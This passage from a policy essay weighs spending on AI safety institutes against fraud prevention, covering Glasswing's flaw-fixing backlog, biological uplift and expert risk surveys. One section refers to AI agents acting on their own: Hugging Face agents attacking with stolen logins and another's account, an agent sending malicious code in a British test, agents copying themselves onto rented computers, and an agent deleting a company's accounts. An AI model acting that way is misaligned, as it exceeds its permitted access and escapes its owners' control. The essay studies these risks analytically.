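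After someone finds a flaw, a security expert still has to reproduce it and judge how serious it is, and someone has to report it to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers then write and test a fix, and every user has to install it. Testing takes time because a bad fix can do damage of its own. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

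Companies that could repair their own code made quick progress. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Early access to the model also helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

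Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. By the same date the model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. People had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs.

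Anthropic said in May that many reports were still within the 90-day period and that it expected more fixes soon. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that by November only 217 of the 37,966 suspected flaws in Anthropic's records were marked as fixed, and only 15 of those fixes had been added since early September.

VulnCheck's figure of 217 makes the project look worse than it was, because it counts only flaws with the status "fixed" in the public ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the figure with Anthropic's data and found that maintainers had published repairs for 629 flaws. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone.

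Comparing repairs with all 37,966 suspected flaws is also unfair, because Anthropic had told maintainers about only 5,087, of which they had repaired about one in eight. Most entries in the public ledger appeared after 8 September, so some maintainers may have had little time. The figures exclude repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, so outsiders can't judge the project as a whole. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier criticises the company for withholding details and expecting the public to trust it.

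Even on the more favourable count, most of the known flaws in open-source software were still unfixed when the buffer was running out. Some of the reports also wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no security flaw and another six were of low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic admits that it doesn't have enough people to check its findings, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for every finding.

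VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but a successful project would produce the same result, because its purpose is to close flaws before anyone exploits them. It is more worrying that Anthropic's records mark more than 1,600 findings as duplicates of known ones, because this suggests that others can often find the same flaws. A flaw gets repaired sooner when a defender finds it first, but a criminal could find it just as easily.

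### Clearing the backlog

Governments and companies have begun to fund repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* describes Gold Eagle, a US programme announced in July 2026 and meant to collect flaw reports in one place and speed up repairs. The article also lists five industry projects announced within about two months. One of them, Project Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, is a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers, TechTarget reports.

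These projects address the right problem, since one clearing house could spare maintainers from reading the same report many times. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Messages to the security team of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. But the projects are only a few months old, and there are no figures yet on how many repairs they have produced.

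AI may also help write the repairs. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for scanning and repairing code, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Most were companies fixing their own software, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer. This suggests that the main shortage is of people with the time and authority to approve changes, which giving more organisations access to Mythos wouldn't fix.

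### Hospitals, schools and water companies

The organisations that most need stronger defences are often the least able to build them. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hospitals, utilities and ports have long spent too little on security and have got away with it partly because skilled attackers were scarce. As AI makes attacks cheaper, criminals can go after targets that used to be not worth the effort.

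Cleaveland thinks it is unrealistic to expect a dentist's office, a food bank or a rural water company to install every update promptly, let alone run AI agents to defend itself. Free software doesn't solve this, because these organisations lack the staff to use it. Cleaveland cites a study in which water companies with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme as those working alone.

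Anthropic's first partners were mostly large firms. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It also invited American states and other government agencies to join a separate group, capped at 100 members, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). These groups are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic estimates will probably need the most advanced tools.

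A school doesn't necessarily need a powerful model of its own. In May 2026 criminals used a flaw in Canvas, a popular teaching platform, to steal names, email addresses and private messages, and disrupted classes at more than 8,000 schools and universities. The platform's maker could have protected all of them from this attack by finding and fixing the flaw first. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore suggest starting with companies that have many customers and with services whose failure would do the most damage, such as water and electricity.

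Hospitals are harder to protect from a distance, because they run old equipment that they can't easily take out of service. An American research agency is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems. Engineers can test these tools on a digital copy of a hospital before using them on a real one. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) describes a more immediate scheme, which the White House's cyber office launched in October. For six months, companies including Microsoft and Cisco will defend the networks of rural hospitals for free, replace risky old devices and supply backup equipment for use after an attack.

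The scheme offers the hands-on help that Cleaveland calls for, but it covers only rural hospitals in one state, and the government hasn't said what will happen after the six months. American healthcare organisations reported 804 large data breaches in 2025, affecting more than 140 million people. Such small schemes can't yet replace limits on powerful models, though they would also reduce harm from criminals who don't use AI.

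### Biology

Besides finding instructions, someone trying to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and master practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to intervene at these steps, for example by tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. These measures work whether the attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course.

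AI can make the planning easier. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for work with a virus. Some used advanced models, while others had only the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds compare successes with failures, so having 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. Suppose 20 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone. Their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives about 1.18, which corresponds to 54 successes out of 100. At the ends of the interval, the number would be 41 or 66, so the effect is large even at the lower end.

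But the study measured plans on paper. A beginner with a feasible plan can still contaminate a sample or misread a result, and most of the obstacles in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument come after planning. A trial in which beginners do the laboratory work is a better test of whether AI helps them past those obstacles.

A lack of practical skill may also become less of an obstacle. AISI found that by 2025 the best models' advice on failed experiments was up to 90% better than human experts' advice, though the models still struggled to complete some design tasks from beginning to end. These results cover models released up to October 2025, so they probably understate what current models can do.

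Screening DNA orders is one of the most promising physical controls. Laboratories commonly buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies, which can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A company that screens refuses the order if the sequence looks dangerous and the customer has no good reason to want it.

Screening DNA orders is itself a chokepoint, and it has some of the weaknesses that Narayanan and Kapoor see in limits on AI. If nine suppliers out of ten screen their orders, an attacker can look for the tenth. Screening also depends on recognising a sequence as dangerous, which is harder if the sequence is new. But it has one advantage over limits on models: someone has to make each piece of DNA, whereas people can copy a model's parameters endlessly for almost nothing.

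Recovering from a biological attack is much harder than recovering from a cyberattack. A company can restore its files from a backup, but a vaccine against a new disease takes months to develop and distribute, and deaths can't be reversed. A few extra months to prepare also help defenders less, because they can repair a program in weeks but need far longer to improve hospitals or stockpile protective equipment. It therefore makes sense to keep safeguards on biological questions, even though they will sometimes fail, while also strengthening physical controls.

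Safeguards on closed models won't be enough if open-weight models give the same help a few months later. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. This would preserve most open-weight models while holding back the most dangerous ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that governments would need lasting control over what people may publish to enforce such a rule, and that developers in other countries could ignore it. The objection is weaker if the rule covers only a narrow set of biological abilities, but a single foreign developer could still undo the rule by releasing a model with those abilities.

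### Do the same defences work against AI acting on its own?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that defences against misuse will also protect people from AI systems that act against their users' intentions. The incidents of 2026 partly support this. Replacing the exposed login details at Hugging Face in time would have kept out a human thief as well as the agents. In the British test, the maintainer would presumably have refused the malicious code whether a person or an AI had sent it.

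Other defences help only if the AI system has to pass through them:

| Defence | Against a criminal using AI | Against an agent acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software flaws | Blocks attacks that need the flaw | Blocks the same attacks |
| Checks on bank payments | Stop some fraud | Help only if the agent has to pay for something |
| Screening DNA orders | Makes it harder to obtain dangerous material | Helps only if the agent has to order DNA |
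| Backups | Restore lost files, but don't keep stolen ones secret | The same |

Payment and identity checks could hinder an agent that tried to rent computers to copy itself onto. But the agent could avoid them by using someone else's account, as the Hugging Face agents did for their attack.

Defences against intruders also offer little protection against an agent that its owner has given access. If a company lets an agent into its files to tidy them and the agent deletes the past year's accounts, there is no security flaw to repair, because the agent used the access it had. A backup would restore the accounts, but preventing the deletion would require the company to limit or monitor what the agent does and the developer to train it better.

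Some resilience measures could make AI systems harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to AI for defenders and more competition, including through the release of open-weight models. They acknowledge that such policies could backfire if a superintelligent AI appeared, since no one could withdraw a dangerous system that thousands of people were running. They would still pursue these policies, but cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

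Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of their other proposals to help however AI develops. These include early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI. California's SB 53 already contains versions of the last three, so their approach to resilience includes some regulation of AI developers.

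## How should resources be divided?

Governments should divide money according to how much harm the next pound or dollar would prevent. Nobody has measured this well enough to show that money should move from safety institutes to fighting fraud, or the other way round. The American institute costs so little that closing it would free hardly any money for the police. In a recent survey, experts thought misuse was at least as likely to cause a catastrophe as AI systems acting on their own, so even someone who cares only about misuse has a reason to pay for testing models.

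### What the next pound prevents

The benefit of extra spending is the chance that a harm happens, multiplied by the damage it would do, multiplied by the share of that damage the spending removes:

benefit = p × D × r

Here p is the yearly probability of the harm, D is the damage and r is the share removed. The example below uses invented figures.

Suppose fraud costs a country £5 billion a year. It happens every year, so p is 1. If another £10 million for police and bank checks removes 0.2% of the fraud, the benefit is:

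1 × £5 billion × 0.2% = £10 million

The same country also faces a possible disaster that would cost £10 trillion and has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. If another £10 million for testing AI models removes 0.05% of the risk, the benefit is:

0.001 × £10 trillion × 0.05% = £5 million

The money saves £10 million if spent against fraud but £5 million if spent on testing, which removes 0.05% of the disaster's expected damage of £10 billion a year. Fraud is therefore the better use of the money, even though it causes half as much expected damage. Testing becomes the better use if it removes more than 0.1% of the risk. If the yearly chance of the disaster is only 1 in 10,000, removing 0.05% of the risk saves just £0.5 million.

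The disaster in this example could be harm that an AI causes autonomously, or it could be misuse, such as terrorists designing a pathogen with a chatbot's help. Moving £10 million from testing to fraud prevention because most harm comes from misuse may therefore take money away from preventing a different kind of misuse.

The formula applies to the next £10 million, not to the whole budget. An institute's first few testers will probably find the easiest jailbreaks, so the hundredth will find fewer. Fraud teams also run out of easy cases. So even if fraud prevention does more good now, it makes sense to move money there only until another £10 million would prevent as much harm in either place.

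### How much is a catastrophe worth preventing?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a similar formula to estimate what a society should spend to keep AI from wiping out humanity. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best division is:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

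Here, s is the share of income spent on prevention. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth, measured in years of consumption. When American agencies assess safety rules, they commonly value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a 1% risk of extinction and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

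Jones ran a fuller version of the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. Under Jones's main assumptions, prevention is not worth paying for if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption about how much spending reduces risk, for which Jones had no data. The main version assumes that half of the risk can't be removed at any price, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The model also combines "bad actors" and a superintelligent AI into a single risk, so it is about the total budget for preventing catastrophes and can't show how to divide that budget between misuse and loss of control.

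Even so, actual spending is far below what the model implies it should be. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so 1% would be about $850 each, and even a thousandth of that would be 85 cents. The American institute costs about three cents per person, though this comparison doesn't show that the institute is the best place to spend the money.

Jones's main results count only people alive today. Longtermists, who give great weight to people in the distant future, also argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, think democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. In their view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

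### Are the probabilities any good?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. For extinction from AI, there are no past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters have only their own judgment.

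Those judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, put it at a hundredth of that or less.

A good forecasting record doesn't settle who is right about rare disasters. A forecaster could be perfect except that she never gives any event less than a 1% chance. She could then overestimate the chance of a rare disaster a thousandfold, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that she is worse than a perfect forecaster.

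They also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take part in such exercises. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers some support. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a mean chance of 16.2% and a median of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% before it began. The two polls also differed in wording and date, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

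Another difficulty, described in *Dark Speculation* (2025), is that nobody can list all the disasters that advanced AI might cause. A forecaster can't assign a probability to an event that no one has thought of.

These objections are good reasons not to treat 1 in 1,000 as a measurement. But a government that spends nothing on a danger also relies on a judgment that the risk is too small or too hard to reduce. One reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. If the forecasts are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would increase the risk, as they claim.

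A government can also work with a range of probabilities. The table below keeps the disaster at £10 trillion and shows how much £10 million spent on testing would save under nine sets of assumptions. The fraud spending saves £10 million in every case.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Testing removes 0.01% of the risk | Testing removes 0.05% | Testing removes 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £10 million | £50 million | £500 million |
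| 1 in 1,000 | £1 million | £5 million | £50 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | £0.1 million | £0.5 million | £5 million |

Testing does better than the fraud spending in three cases, equally well in one and worse in five. Yet if all nine cases are equally likely, testing saves £69 million on average, mostly because of the single case worth £500 million. Someone who wants the best average result would therefore choose testing, but fraud prevention does better in most cases, and some people would choose it for that reason. People can agree on the probabilities and still disagree about the budget, because they differ on how much weight to give the one extreme case.

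Some researchers are trying to narrow the ranges. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that break a disaster into steps and estimate each one separately, as American engineers did for nuclear reactors in 1975. For a cyberattack, the steps might be getting into a network, avoiding detection and causing damage. Some of these methods give broad bands instead of exact figures and record every assumption. But researchers have not agreed on a best method, and an AI system can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance. The EU's code of practice does not define the "state of the art" methods that developers are supposed to use to model risk.

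Military planners have long prepared for crises without first agreeing on the odds, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. They choose plausible, serious scenarios and look for plans that they can adapt if events turn out differently. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk proved negligible.

### What do experts expect?

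For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk and asked about misuse separately from other dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

For each danger within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, covered harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones.

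| Danger | Chance of catastrophe within five years, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks, where people deliberately use AI to do harm | 21% | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities, which could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Misalignment, where AI acts against people's goals or values | About 17% | 9% |

These results slightly support the critics' premise, because the experts thought catastrophic misuse a little more likely than catastrophic misalignment. But the difference is only about four percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks alone is 15.1% to 27.5%. The categories also overlap, so the survey can't show that misuse accounts for most of the expected damage.

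The misuse category covers biological weapons, malware and autonomous weapons, including those that governments build. The critics want to fight other kinds of misuse, such as fraud and sexual deepfakes, which belong to a separate category.

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts who should deal with each danger. For nearly every danger, the experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They agreed especially strongly that developers are responsible for dealing with malicious use. Many people who consider misuse one of the worst dangers therefore see it as a reason to focus on developers, while the critics conclude the opposite.

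These figures are a poor guide to how much of each risk spending could remove. Practical measures cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by nine points and the risk from misalignment by eight, but the survey didn't ask how well any particular measure works. It also left "practical" vague, so each expert may have imagined different measures. And a risk that starts higher has more room to fall, so similar drops don't mean the two risks are equally easy to reduce.

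The percentages may well be too high. The participants were not trained forecasters, some had volunteered, and people may worry most about the dangers they study. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though this is partly because they used a stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths.

Estimates for some kinds of misuse are probably more reliable than those for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts can draw on the history of cybercrime but have no comparable record for misalignment. Since the survey, the agents' attacks of 2026 have provided a record of small incidents, but nobody could use it to calculate the chance of a catastrophe.

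### What the institutes cost

The American institute gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer puts the American institute's budget at about $15 million this year and the British one at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer's American figure is higher because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

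The American institute's regular funding is the same as in the previous two fiscal years. A bill in Congress would double it to $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Public spending on fighting fraud is harder to total, because police forces, prosecutors and regulators each pay for part of it and most of their cases don't involve AI. For a sense of scale, British payment firms spend £44 million to £56 million a year on extra prevention and administration under the refund rule, and an American research agency is putting more than $40 million into security tools for hospitals. Each costs several times as much as running the American institute for a year.

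If the United States closed its institute and spent the $10 million on fraud prevention instead, the spending would break even if it prevented about 1% of the AI-linked losses that Americans reported in 2025, or 0.05% of all reported losses. That seems achievable. Britain's refund rule may have cut fraud by £73 million a year, or £1.30 to £1.66 for every pound firms spent. At the same rate, $10 million would prevent $13 million to $17 million of fraud.

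The institute could plausibly prevent as much damage as the same money spent on fighting fraud. If experts are right that there is a 21% chance of catastrophic misuse within five years, and the damage would be $100 billion, the expected damage is $21 billion. Over those five years the institute would cost $50 million, which could otherwise prevent $65 million to $83 million of fraud. To prevent as much damage, the institute would have to remove 0.3% to 0.4% of the risk. But if the experts' estimate is 100 times too high, it would have to remove 31% to 40%, and it is hard to believe that any small testing body could do that.

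This comparison is rough because the refund rule's average result may not hold for the next $10 million, some of the fraud it stopped may have moved elsewhere, and much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall outside the United States. Still, it shows that both uses of the money could be worthwhile. If they are, the government should pay for both and take the money from something less useful.

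Much of the cost of either strategy also falls outside public budgets. Banks pay for refunds, and AI companies pay for their own safety reports. Repealing the rules for AI developers would save those companies money, but none of it would go to the police.

Skilled staff are scarce too, but the two strategies mostly need different people. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science and technology official, told Congress in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. If the institute closed, most of its staff would probably go there instead of becoming fraud investigators.

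### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The two strategies may compete more for attention than for money. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" when AI already posed risks. The complaint is that dramatic stories about the future make people care less about the harm AI is doing now.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how serious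 they would be.

The items about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

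The experiments measured the effect of a few headlines, not years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every harm as serious, while a parliament has to decide which bill to debate first. The results are therefore much better evidence about public opinion than about governments.

There is less evidence that governments were distracted. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025), who teaches at Georgetown University, argues that extinction has always been a distraction from urgent risks, and says the Seoul summit of May 2024 emphasised safety and excluded almost all other concerns about AI. But MacCarthy says the British and American institutes worked on real risks, such as biological weapons and hacking, and wants such testing to continue. MacCarthy is criticising summits and slogans, which is no reason to close the institutes.

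Governments that stop talking about extinction may not turn to misuse instead. The Paris summit of February 2025 largely ignored extinction, and JD Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates that the future of AI "will not be won by handwringing about safety". The final statement gave priority to innovation. Attention seems to have shifted mostly to economic growth rather than to fraud or deepfakes, although Britain's institute did take on more work on crime that month.

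Governments have also acted against both misuse and the risks of autonomous AI. The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act while the American institute was operating, and the EU's AI Act covers both frontier models and sexual deepfakes. These laws make it hard to argue that concern about autonomous AI has kept governments from acting against misuse, though lawmakers might have dealt with deepfakes sooner if they had heard less about extinction.

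Narayanan and Kapoor think governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and they would welcome more spending if fear of AI led to it. But they warn against treating bioterrorism as an AI problem, because officials might then pay for measures aimed at AI and neglect controls on dangerous materials. Moving money from testing to fraud prevention wouldn't solve this, because none of it would go to those controls.

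### Spending that serves both aims

Some spending reduces only one kind of harm, while other spending reduces several:

| Spending | Everyday fraud and sexual deepfakes | Catastrophic misuse | Autonomous harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank checks and refunds | Reduces some fraud | Little effect | Little effect |
| Removing sexual images | Limits the spread of deepfakes | No effect | No effect |
| Testing safeguards | Helps with closed models | Helps with closed models | Helps if the safeguard also stops agents |
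| Testing hacking ability | Little direct effect | Warns defenders | Warns defenders |
| Studying what agents do without instructions | Little effect | Little effect | Helps developers find and fix faults |
| Repairing software flaws | Protects some data that fraudsters use | Blocks some cyberattacks | Blocks some attacks by agents |

A measure that serves several aims isn't necessarily the best use of money. Suppose spending £10 million on repairing software removes 0.02% of the risk of the £10 trillion disaster. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, that is worth £2 million a year. If the repairs also prevent 0.1% of the fraud, that is worth another £5 million. The total of £7 million is still less than the £10 million that the specialised fraud spending would save.

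Measures with several uses are still attractive when the probabilities are uncertain. If the disaster turned out to be impossible, the software repairs would still save £5 million, while a test of whether agents try to escape would save nothing. Someone who doubts the forecasts should therefore favour software repairs over narrower work on loss of control, even if the narrower work does better on average.

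Splitting the budget equally may not be a safe compromise, because some policies undermine others. For example, a government could spend half its money on spreading open-weight models to defenders and half on restricting who can use powerful AI. Bank checks and model testing, by contrast, don't make each other less effective.

Both sides can also support spending on research into what works. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that very little is known about how criminals use AI, and they favour more funding for research on risks. Suppose the disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and testing is equally likely to remove 0.01% or 0.5% of the risk. A government that didn't know which figure was right would choose testing, because it would save £25.5 million on average, compared with £10 million from fraud prevention. If a study could reveal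 the true figure, the government would switch to fraud prevention whenever testing was ineffective, and the average saving would rise to £30 million. The study would therefore be worth up to £4.5 million.

Some of this research would be simple. A police service could give extra fraud investigators to half of its districts, chosen at random, and compare fraud losses a year later. Before opening a safety institute's report, an AI company could record the flaws it had already found. The flaws that appeared only in the institute's report would show how much the outside testers had added.
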